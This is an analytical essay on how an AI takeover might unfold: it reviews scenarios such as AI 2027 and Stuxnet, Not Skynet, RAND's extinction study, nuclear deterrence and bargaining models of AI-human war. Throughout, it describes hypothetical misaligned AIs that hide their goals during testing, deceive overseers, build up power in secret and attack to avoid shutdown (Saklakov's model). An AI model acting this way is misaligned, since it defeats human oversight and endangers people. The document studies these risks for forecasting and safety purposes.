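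For the neighbours, this would be like living beside a hostile state whose strength they could only guess at. The standoff could last for years, unlike a scenario in which everyone drops dead without warning. It would fall somewhere between hidden preparation and open conflict, and either side could end it by attacking.

International rivalry might produce such a base without any plot. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* suggests that the United States and China could each build AI laboratories with their own power supplies and protection against missiles, to guard against each other. If the AIs inside turned hostile, they would already have a defended base. The same rivalry could start a war between humans before human-level AI existed, if one country bombed the other's laboratories to stop it from developing it first.

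Karnofsky doesn't think building fewer AIs would remove the danger. He describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs using a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that got loose there could multiply with little competition. But it would find fewer robots and automated weapons to take over, so it would have to build more before it could fight.

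### Four scenarios

The race ending of AI 2027 describes a build-up in detail, though its AI is much cleverer than Karnofsky's. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 followed by an "industrial explosion" in 2028 and 2029. At first the AI directs people to build things, and then robots build factories that make more robots. The United States and China both set aside zones where the robot economy can operate freely, since neither wants to fall behind. The two countries also reach a deal to calm their rivalry, without realising that the AIs on both sides are misaligned.

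The AI in this story never escapes from its company, OpenBrain. Lifland explains that the leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an AI that escaped would probably fall behind those that stayed. If it stays, executives and then officials come to depend on its advice. This plan would work less well if several companies had equally good AIs, because a government could turn to a competitor.

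Lifland says the AI waits more than two years after becoming superintelligent because it has little to lose by waiting. It thinks people are very unlikely to take back control, and it wants to be extremely confident that it can survive without them. Lifland concedes that it is slightly odd for the AI to be so sure of its control while still doubting its supplies, and says the team did not think much about the exact timing.

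Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a more gradual change. CCF is the Compute-Centric Framework, a report by Tom Davidson that forecasts fast but continuous progress, with no sudden leap by one AI. In this scenario, people hand over much of the economy, and perhaps the armed forces, to millions of near-human AI assistants to keep up with other countries. Power shifts over three or four years, and there may never be a moment when the AIs "go rogue".

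Alexander compares humans in this world to Native Americans facing European settlers. Native leaders knew that Europeans threatened their independence, but a leader losing a war against a rival might still invite in the British, and the rival would then need the French. They could all see what was happening but couldn't coordinate well enough to stop it. The comparison also suggests that AIs would lose more than they gained by attacking while people could still do serious damage. That ability shrinks as AIs take over more of the economy, so by the time an attack is worthwhile, it is likely to be one-sided.

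*Stuxnet, Not Skynet* takes its title from a computer worm and the machine enemy in *The Terminator*. Stuxnet damaged Iranian nuclear equipment while showing the technicians normal readings. In the essay's story, a superhuman AI secretly gains control of all the leading AI laboratories and gives them a steady stream of inventions. The AI controls what people see. Within a few years the rival powers have automated their economies and armies, perhaps under pressure from a war that the AI arranged. According to the essay, automating the economy is the hard part, because until then the AI, like Sable, still needs people.

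Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* describes how an AI could attack before that work is complete. As Lifland recalls the story, an AI releases a disease that kills many people and gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. The survivors then do the jobs that robots cannot yet do.

| Scenario | Preparation | Open conflict | Who notices, and when | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
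| AI 2027, race ending | Nearly three years, from September 2027 to mid-2030 | Hours for most people; drones then hunt survivors | Researchers find warning signs in 2027 and a leak makes them public; the race continues | Extinction |
| Clymer's story, as Lifland recalls it | Two years for the whole takeover, going by the title | Length not stated | Governments, at the latest when the AI offers them vaccines | Many die; cooperating countries get vaccines |
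| *Tales of Takeover*, the darker versions | Three or four years of shifting power | Possibly none | Many people see the shift, but can't tell which AIs are misaligned | From survival as a weak minority to extermination |
| *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* | "A few years" of automation | A final blow, length not stated | Almost nobody before the final blow | Disempowerment, then extinction |

None of these stories contains a long war between well-matched sides, though *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* allows for a messier version. The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs involved battles, setbacks and three Aztec emperors, and a machine conquest might also go wrong in places before it succeeded.

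The stories differ more over secrecy. In *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* the AI has to fool almost everyone for years. In AI 2027 a departing employee gives the *New York Times* a memo listing the warning signs, and the company carries on because China is only months behind. In Alexander's story, people can see their influence shrinking. Rivalry between countries can therefore let a build-up continue with much less deception, which makes a long build-up more believable than if it depended on a perfect secret.

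But people would have to keep giving AIs control of more machines throughout the build-up. A reader who commented on *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* objected that if humans kept control of dangerous equipment, such as robot factories and military drones, the story could never reach its last step. The paper would presumably reply that countries which held back would lose to those that did not. That claim about how governments behave under pressure could be false even if AI becomes as capable as the story assumes.

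### What the AI 2027 authors have revised

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually every intellectual task, but they were not confident in that date. Their estimates of when the chance would reach 50% ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can come before the even-odds date when a forecaster gives some weight to much later years. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complained that several newspapers had confused the two.

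Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's even-odds date was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. In April 2026 the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave earlier dates for a related milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's date for that moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

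The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. It estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027. It also slowed its model of takeoff somewhat, because companies need time to retrain their AIs before they can benefit from new methods. It judged that the scenario had correctly predicted the growth of automated coding in early 2026, but had been wrong to predict that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of the year.

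The group has also reconsidered OpenBrain's commanding lead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a new scenario in which two competitors are only a month behind the leader, which the group thought closer to the real state of the industry. Lifland now thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill every human, and recalls that many of the authors were close to 50 per cent when they published the original scenario. Keeping people alive might take very few of an AI's resources, so even a slight concern for them could be enough for it to spare them. These revisions bear much more on when a dangerous AI might appear than on how long it would prepare before it attacked.

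### What a scenario can show

A reader's comment on *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* distinguishes forecasting from "exploratory engineering", which shows that something could work under stated assumptions, even if hardly anyone expects all of them to hold. Scenarios are good for exploratory engineering. If someone says that software could never defeat humanity because it has no hands, one coherent story in which people build the hands is enough to answer them. Writing a scenario also forces an author to decide who maintains the power stations and what the generals are doing, details the author could skip in an abstract argument.

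It doesn't follow that the story in AI 2027 is likely. AI 2027 describes its own undertaking as "an impossible task", like predicting the course of a third world war. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, yet still says that the climb to superhuman AI in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. Lifland recalls giving a probability of only about 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the story's AI ends up with, which were chosen because the story had to specify some.

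An author also can't fix this by always writing down the most probable next event. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A writer who goes month by month would leave it out every time, although there is an 84 per cent chance that it happens at least once in five years. The resulting story would be too calm. But in a more eventful story, any particular surprise will probably not occur.

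The authors also tried to write an ending in which people slowed AI down for longer than a few months and things went well, but they could not make the politics realistic. This is some evidence that a long pause would be hard to arrange, though it also reflects what one small group could imagine in 2025.

Some of the scenarios are also not independent. Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, helped Alexander with *Tales of Takeover*, and Alexander later rewrote the drafts of AI 2027 to make them more engaging. Both stories describe a shift of power that takes about three years, but they draw on too much of the same thinking to count as separate estimates.

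## The case that humans would be hard to beat

Sceptics suspect that humans have more to fight with than takeover stories suggest. Eight billion people live in almost every climate on earth, and their ancestors survived plagues, famines and world wars. Machines need electricity, spare parts and someone to install them. If AI strengthens attackers, it might also strengthen defenders. Several governments also own weapons that could destroy any data centre.

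These obstacles would help humans in different ways. Some would make it hard to kill the last few humans but would not help an army hold a city. Others could make an AI wait years before attacking, or turn a quick attack into a long fight.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse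 of civilisation as extinction.

The team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate damage to the climate. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

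A pandemic could come closer. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 of eight billion people alive, a disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent. The team thought engineered diseases could probably be almost that deadly to the people they infected. It would be harder to reach communities that shut themselves off once they understood what was happening.

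Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, however, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their manufacture on a huge scale without inspectors noticing. Even then, the planet would take years to heat up, and people could spend those years attacking the factories.

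The RAND report's conclusions, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, are less comforting than its starting hypothesis. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out extinction in the pandemic scenario, or tell whether it was likely. They called the climate scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. They also warned that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. RAND found that extinction would be difficult and would have to be deliberate, but did not find it impossible.

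The pandemic arithmetic is also weak evidence about who would win a war. If the disease killed at random, an army of a million would have about a hundred soldiers left, and a city of half a million would have fifty inhabitants. The survivors could not keep a power station running, let alone recapture one. Armies and governments would stop working at a far lower death rate than the one RAND was looking for.

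### Four capabilities

According to the report, an AI would need four things to threaten extinction in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to work with key "cyber-physical systems", meaning machinery under computer control, such as chemical plants
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not detect it

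Each of these would slow an AI down or make it easier to catch. For example, an AI whose only objective was power could stop when people stopped resisting, but one whose objective was to kill everyone would have to pursue them into remote valleys, ships and bunkers. If people discovered that objective, they would have no reason to surrender. The AI would also have to hide it during its developers' tests for as long as they could still retrain it.

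An AI would take longer to acquire machinery than software, because factories, laboratories and weapons have owners and guards. It would have to break into them or wait for people to connect it to them, and someone might discover a break-in before the AI could benefit from it.

An AI would probably take longest to become independent of human maintainers. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, needs them for three years. The RAND team argues that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI could avoid this if it had enough robots to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. It could hardly build that many in secret, though people might build them willingly, as they do in AI 2027.

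The AI could hide all of this work through deception, but the longer the work takes, the more chances people have to discover it. If there were a 2 per cent chance each month that somebody uncovered the plot, the AI would have a 48 per cent chance of staying hidden for three years and a 9 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten. Nobody knows the real figure, and it might fall as people came to trust the AI. Discovery might also have no effect, like the leaked memo in AI 2027. But Yampolskiy's machine, which waits for decades, would have to keep the monthly risk extremely low the whole time.

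Vermeer thinks an AI would need all four capabilities to cause extinction. He also finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

### Control first, killing later

Critics who study existential risk replied the following month that RAND had used the wrong threshold. They argued that people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. Their example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Those deaths came to roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. In RAND's pandemic example, humanity avoids extinction because that same share of people survives. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill everyone by any method, over centuries if necessary.

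The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch army was already losing when the bombing came on the fifth day of the invasion, and most people could expect to survive an occupation. If people knew that an AI was planning their extinction, it could not credibly promise them survival, though it might lie about its plans. Still, the critics are right that an AI would not have to kill everyone to win, and that it could take its time afterwards.

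RAND's result is therefore evidence about extinction much more than about defeat. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also insist on distinguishing these outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered people could not intervene, adapt or survive somewhere. Survivors in remote places would prolong the aftermath of a war, but they would prolong the open conflict only if they could organise.

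Some of the four capabilities would also matter in a war of conquest. An AI trying to rule humans would still need machinery and have to hide its preparations, so these requirements would delay almost any attack. It would have less need to replace its human maintainers, because it could force the survivors to work or trade with them for their labour. In Joshua Clymer's story, the AI gives survivors vaccines in exchange for work.

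### Would defences improve too?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 essay that the attack in the AI 2027 scenario might not work. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than in the scenario, but accepts its timetable for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to protect themselves stays roughly the same, although medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts the essay and answers it point by point.

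For biological defence, Buterin proposes better ventilation and air filters, ultraviolet lamps, constant testing for unfamiliar germs, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, prompt quarantine by a factor of three and stronger immunity by a factor of one and a half, which multiply to eighteen. If the disease were about as contagious as measles, and each patient would otherwise infect fifteen others, each would now infect 0.83 on average and the outbreak would die out. This calculation assumes that the measures work independently and that most people have them, and an engineered disease might evade one of them. But the defence need not be perfect, because an outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

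Buterin is also more optimistic than most experts about computer security. He argues that an AI very good at finding flaws would help attackers at first, but once programmers had it too, they could remove the flaws before releasing their software. One piece of his evidence, a trend of falling error rates that an AI research tool compiled for him, is thin support for such a large claim. His better point is that if 100 million superhuman copies thinking 2,400 times faster than people could not secure our most vital systems, superintelligence may be much less powerful than the scenario supposes.

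To help people resist manipulation, he wants them to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. If time is short, equipping only politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough.

Buterin says a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But if an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk one. Better defences could therefore postpone or prevent a war, even if they could not win it.

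Kokotajlo mainly asks who would build these defences. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy, ally with or crush their competitors, so almost all new technology comes from systems working against us. Abram Demski, another participant, adds that the AIs could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a poor version. Having 100 million brilliant programmers would not help us if they all worked for the other side.

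Tom Davidson, whose report inspired *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, doubts that the AIs could hold back so easily. A company could ask human experts for their best ideas about defence and become suspicious if its AI had missed a very good one. Kokotajlo replies that staff who already trusted the AI would not see a missing project as proof of treachery. He compares them to members of the public, who may wish that OpenAI would reform its governance but do not conclude that it is evil when it doesn't. Yudkowsky, in the same discussion, doubts that defensive AI will keep pace at all, and asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

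A friendly rival AI would improve humans' chances. Kokotajlo agrees that one could prepare for any particular attack in time, but he thinks a rival six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects making it trustworthy to take more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would matter less than Kokotajlo does, because both the takeover and the defences would require years of building.

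Kokotajlo concedes that he can imagine "something more like a messy war than a clean bioweapon decapitation strike", and explains that he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He accepts that Buterin's measures could prevent the AI from winning total victory in a single strike, but he thinks it would still win. He argues that if France protected its power grid against superhuman hackers, for example, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

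AI 2027's lead author and one of its sharpest critics can both picture a longer and messier war than the one in the scenario. They disagree about whether anyone outside the AI's control would have the means to fight it. A country with its own factories, police and defensive AI could hold out for some time, but one that had bought everything from OpenBrain might find that its defences had never worked.

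### Nuclear retaliation

Some countries already have a defence in nuclear weapons. These deter attack because a country could retaliate with them even after suffering a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions under which superintelligence could give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It would have to improve that state's military capability too fast for rivals to catch up or interfere, and it would have to undermine their ability to retaliate. The paper presents these conditions as assumptions made by people who want to race for superintelligence, not as predictions.

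In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubt that AI could easily disable a large nuclear arsenal. The basic technology dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and they say the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The United States also spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. If AI began to threaten these forces, governments could let more people authorise a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Such measures would make deterrence harder to break, but they would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

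Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the practical difficulties of preventing nuclear retaliation on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

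The submarines may be the hardest to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An attacker would have to find all of them at the same time. Suppose a country has twelve at sea and an AI has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 54 per cent chance of finding them all. At 99 per cent each, it would still miss at least one about one time in nine. A breakthrough that revealed every submarine at once would invalidate this calculation, but the defenders could respond with decoys and jamming.

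Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles and destroy them in less than half an hour, while cheap decoys fly alongside the warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least certain about cyberattacks on command systems. But an attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking detection, and the enemy might mistake a test for the start of a war.

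*Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, warns that autonomous weapons could be especially quick to knock out command systems, and perhaps the nuclear weapons themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours. If AI does overcome the nuclear deterrent, the war might therefore be very short.

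Much depends on how fast AI improves. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger comes when AI improves faster than other states can adapt, which could open temporary "windows of vulnerability". Rivals would see someone filling the ocean with sensors and could respond, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how a computer analysed the data it already had.

### Deterring a machine

These arguments are less reassuring if the attacker is a misaligned AI rather than a state. Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize political caution, since a president might doubt that a computer had found every Chinese missile. They also point out that armies take years to absorb new technology. An AI with its own weapons would not need to convince a president. It might be just as cautious about its own chances, but it would not share a president's horror at losing a city.

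A nuclear threat deters an attacker only if it endangers something the attacker values. For a misaligned AI, that would presumably be its computers, power supplies and factories. In the early years these might sit in a few dozen large sites, which would make the AI easier to cripple than any great power. Later, with robot factories on several continents, it might accept the loss of a hundred sites and rebuild. One surviving submarine, which could be enough to deter an American president, might not deter the AI at that stage. Nuclear weapons therefore give an AI a strong reason to spread out before it fights, which lengthens its hidden preparation. If it attacked too soon, they could also prolong the open conflict or lead to the AI's defeat.

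People would also have to know where to aim. In AI 2027 the machines' factories are in the United States and China, so a government using the deterrent would have to bomb its own territory or a nuclear rival's. An AI might even turn the weapons against their owners. RAND's report considers how it could deceive leaders into a nuclear war with each other, though this would be dangerous for an AI that still needed human technicians and a working power grid.

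Finally, nuclear deterrence works only against threats that seem serious enough to justify a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. An AI could likewise avoid retaliation by gaining influence through contracts, advice and automated services, since no single step would justify a launch. The people in command of the nuclear submarines could lose control of all important decisions while the submarines were still on patrol.

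## The case that there would be no war: settlement or slow loss of control

Most conflicts between states end without a war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* applies this to machines. It argues that rational parties who know enough about each other and can negotiate usually find war riskier and more wasteful than trade, so AIs with goals unlike ours might still prefer a compromise. Other writers expect no war because they think people may hand over control to AIs so gradually that they never decide to fight, and eventually can't.

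### A deal that both sides prefer

Political scientists analyse settlements with the bargaining model of war, in which wars happen only when two sides cannot find or trust a deal that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the model with two rivals who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each rival (half of $100, minus the $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

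The same reasoning applies to a war between AIs and humans. Suppose that the disputed prize is worth 1, that the AIs would win a war with probability *p*, and that each side would lose *c* by fighting. War is then worth *p* − *c* to the AIs and 1 − *p* − *c* to the humans. Any deal that gives the AIs a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* is better than war for both sides. If *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.1, the AIs would get between 0.6 and 0.8 of the prize. Humans would keep between 0.2 and 0.4, while war is worth only 0.2 to them.

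So the stronger side's expectation of gain does not explain a war, because the weaker side should be willing to concede about as much without fighting. Fearon argues that a good explanation has to identify what stopped the two sides from agreeing.

The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. A misaligned AI might not meet either condition. If its goal required the whole planet, half would be useless to it, and it would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half.

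Fearon thinks rivals can usually settle a dispute over an indivisible prize by making side payments, taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. *Freeing Thucydides* extends this to AIs, arguing that even rational agents with incompatible goals would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a fight that would harm them both, unless one of them valued the other's losses for their own sake. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* points out that the loser of the lottery has no reason to concede rather than fight, unless some prior commitment binds it. Powell (2006) therefore treats disputes over indivisible things as commitment problems.

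### Why the weaker side might strike first

Commitment is especially hard when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AIs have a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, but their chance will rise to 0.95 in the next period and stay there. The prize now yields a benefit in every period, and the damage from a war is permanent. If humans fight today, they can expect 1 − 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.2, in every period.

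If humans keep the peace, the AIs can offer them at most a share of 1, or everything, today. But from the next period the AIs could expect 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85, from a war, and would accept no less in a deal, which would leave humans at most 0.15. The AIs could promise to be more generous, but nobody could make them keep the promise once they were stronger.

Whether humans should fight depends on how much they care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a benefit that arrives one period later, so a δ of 0.9 means that next year's benefit is worth 90 per cent of this year's. Averaged over all periods, with later ones counting for less, humans do better by fighting if

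0.2 > (1 − δ) + 0.15δ

which is true if δ is more than about 0.94. Fearon's own version counts the cost of the war only once and lets the rising side drive a harder bargain. With the same starting numbers, it gives a threshold of about 0.74, so humans would fight even if they were a good deal less patient.

A fast takeoff also gives humans a stronger reason to start a war early, if they can see it coming. Suppose people discount the future by 5 per cent a year. If the AIs' chance of winning jumped after a month, δ for that month would be about 0.996, and humans should attack at once. If the jump came after ten years, δ for the decade would be about 0.60, and humans should wait and have the ten good years first.

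The humans in this example could have a reason to strike first even if they don't fear an attack. In Fearon's words, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift in power. A rising power may also foresee such a strike and attack first. Either way, the war would start while the AIs still had a 30 per cent chance of losing, and it could be much longer than the one-sided attack that Yudkowsky expects. The risk of a preventive strike gives an AI another motive to prepare in secret, since people can't launch a preventive war against a threat they don't recognise.

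A rising side could also make itself safer to live with by giving up some of its new strength, as an AI might by accepting a limit on its computers. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, doubts such deals would work, because AIs and humans would probably quarrel over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may switch them off. Any compromise on these points would make one side stronger and so let it demand more later.

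### Goldstein's three causes of war

Goldstein accepts that a deal would usually be better than a war but thinks AIs and humans might well fail to reach one. He considers AIs whose goals conflict with ours, who can reason strategically and who have roughly human-level power. His three causes of war are poor information, shifting power and a lack of shared limits.

Poor information can remove the settlement range. Suppose the AIs correctly put their chance of winning at 0.7, but human generals put it at 0.4. The AIs would accept no less than 0.6, and the humans would offer no more than 0.5. With these costs, no deal is possible once the AIs' estimate exceeds the generals' by more than 0.2.

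Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large disagreements about who would win. People can't work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and they would have no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Germs and poison gas may not work on machines. The people in charge might also assume that AIs will always be docile tools, and so feel certain of winning.

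The two sides could try to correct each other's mistakes by talking, but each would have a reason to bluff. Demonstrating a real strength could also destroy it, because an AI that showed it could shut down a power grid would reveal which flaw its opponents needed to repair. A war that began because of such mistakes might be short if the first battles showed who had been wrong, but only if the two sides could then trust each other enough to settle.

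Goldstein expects power to shift because AI improves fairly predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gains new abilities suddenly, and can help build better AI. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, citing later work by Fearon in which rational rivals can avoid war by adjusting their bargain when power shifts gradually.

A lack of shared limits would make a war more destructive. Human enemies often stop at an obvious line that both recognise, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. In the Korean War, for instance, China and the United States kept their fighting to Korea. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling in calling these lines "focal points". He models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers,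 a side should limit itself only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

AIs and humans might find it hard to be that confident. A government may spare enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own, but AIs may have no cities or civilians. Their data centres might be in our cities, so attacking them would kill many people. Even if both sides wanted a small war, they might not be able to work out where to stop.

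Goldstein suggests remedies for each problem:

- To reduce misjudgements, developers could measure AI capabilities more carefully, study how the systems reason, and hold war games that involve AIs.
- To slow the shift in power, governments could cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AIs from improving other AIs.
- To create shared limits, people could distinguish clearly between civilian and military AIs, or give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica. Each side could also publish a "price list" that matched human cities with clusters of computers, an idea adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard.

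He also proposes giving AIs a role in democratic politics, and property rights so that they gain more from trade. Some of these measures could work against each other. An AI state in Antarctica would have a border that both sides could recognise, but it would also be a good place for the headquarters that Karnofsky thinks AIs would need for a revolt. A cap on AI capabilities would slow the shift in power only if rival countries kept to it, which the governments in AI 2027 are unwilling to do.

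### Could anyone trust the deal?

Humans would need to convince the AIs that humans, too, would keep their word. *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (Totschnig, 2025) argues that earlier writers neglected the possibility of an AI attacking people deliberately because it saw them as a threat to its existence. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI in that position.

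In one model, an AI gets one unit of reward per time step and values each step at 99 per cent of the one before. Humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each step. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units to the AI. Seizing control would remove the risk of shutdown and be worth 99 units, minus whatever the AI lost in the fight, so it should attack unless it would lose more than about 49 units. Saklakov proves that if an AI loses nothing by confronting humans, no peaceful arrangement between them is stable, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first.

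This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an attack always succeeds. If a failed attack left the AI with nothing, fighting would be worthwhile only if it had a better than 51 per cent chance of winning, even if the fight did it no other harm. The AI would also have no reason to fight if humans could guarantee never to shut it down, because cooperation would then be worth 100 units. But it would be frightening to give that guarantee to a machine whose goals conflict with ours.

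*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, but it is about bargains between AIs. If an AI offered such a commitment to a government, officials would need a way to check that it was binding, and they might have to rely on another AI for that.

When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, a reader raised the more basic objection that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid, and that an AI disaster might be more like one of those than like a quarrel with a human rival. This could be true of a system that caused harm blindly. It is less convincing for an AI that planned a war, because the AI would have to predict how people would respond, and an AI that can do that can presumably also compare fighting with accepting an offer. It might still reject the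 offer as too small.

### Ants, and the size of the gap

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human power because he thinks bargaining models stop being useful when one side is far stronger. He writes that they can't help us understand people stepping on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. A range of possible settlements may still exist in theory. If an AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it could still offer humans about a thousandth of what the two sides were fighting over. A thousandth of the world's land is roughly the size of Bangladesh. Few of us would call that a compromise, though it might be enough for some people to survive.

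*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do many jobs people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning pipes or spying. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that a colony that size could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day. The obstacle is that we cannot tell ants what we want or what we would pay. AIs, however, will be able to talk to us, so people might remain worth trading with even after losing most of their power.

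Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything people can eventually, though not necessarily as soon as they become powerful. *AGI & War* is more pessimistic. People are currently the most valuable resource in the economy, so an army that kills them destroys much of what it might have gained. If machines did the work, an army would have less reason to spare people. An AI strong enough to take our land would also have little need to buy it.

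The length of a war would therefore depend a great deal on the gap in strength between the two sides. If they were closely matched, a war might be long, but each could do the other serious harm, so they would also have the most to gain from avoiding it. If the AIs were far ahead, they would have little reason to offer generous terms, and any fighting would probably be brief. Humans would get a decent settlement under largely the same conditions that would give them a decent chance in a war. A long war would most likely come from a failure to bargain, such as a misjudgement of strength or a preventive strike, while the sides were still close enough in strength to sustain one.

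That period could be short. Another reader of Goldstein's post doubted his assumption that "human level" covers a wide middle range of AI capabilities. If AIs passed through that range in a few months, there would be little time to negotiate, and humans would know that any deal would soon be out of date.

### Losing control without a fight

In the bargaining model, both sides know they are in a conflict. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose everything without a conflict. In its scenario, AI improves step by step, and no AI has to plot against anyone. Even if each system does exactly what its owner asks, humans as a whole end up unable to command resources or influence what happens to them.

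The argument starts with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are the visible reasons, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that companies, governments and cultures cannot function without people. About 60 per cent of American national output pays for labour, and about 70 per cent of output is consumer spending. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and an ideology that killed all its believers would die out too.

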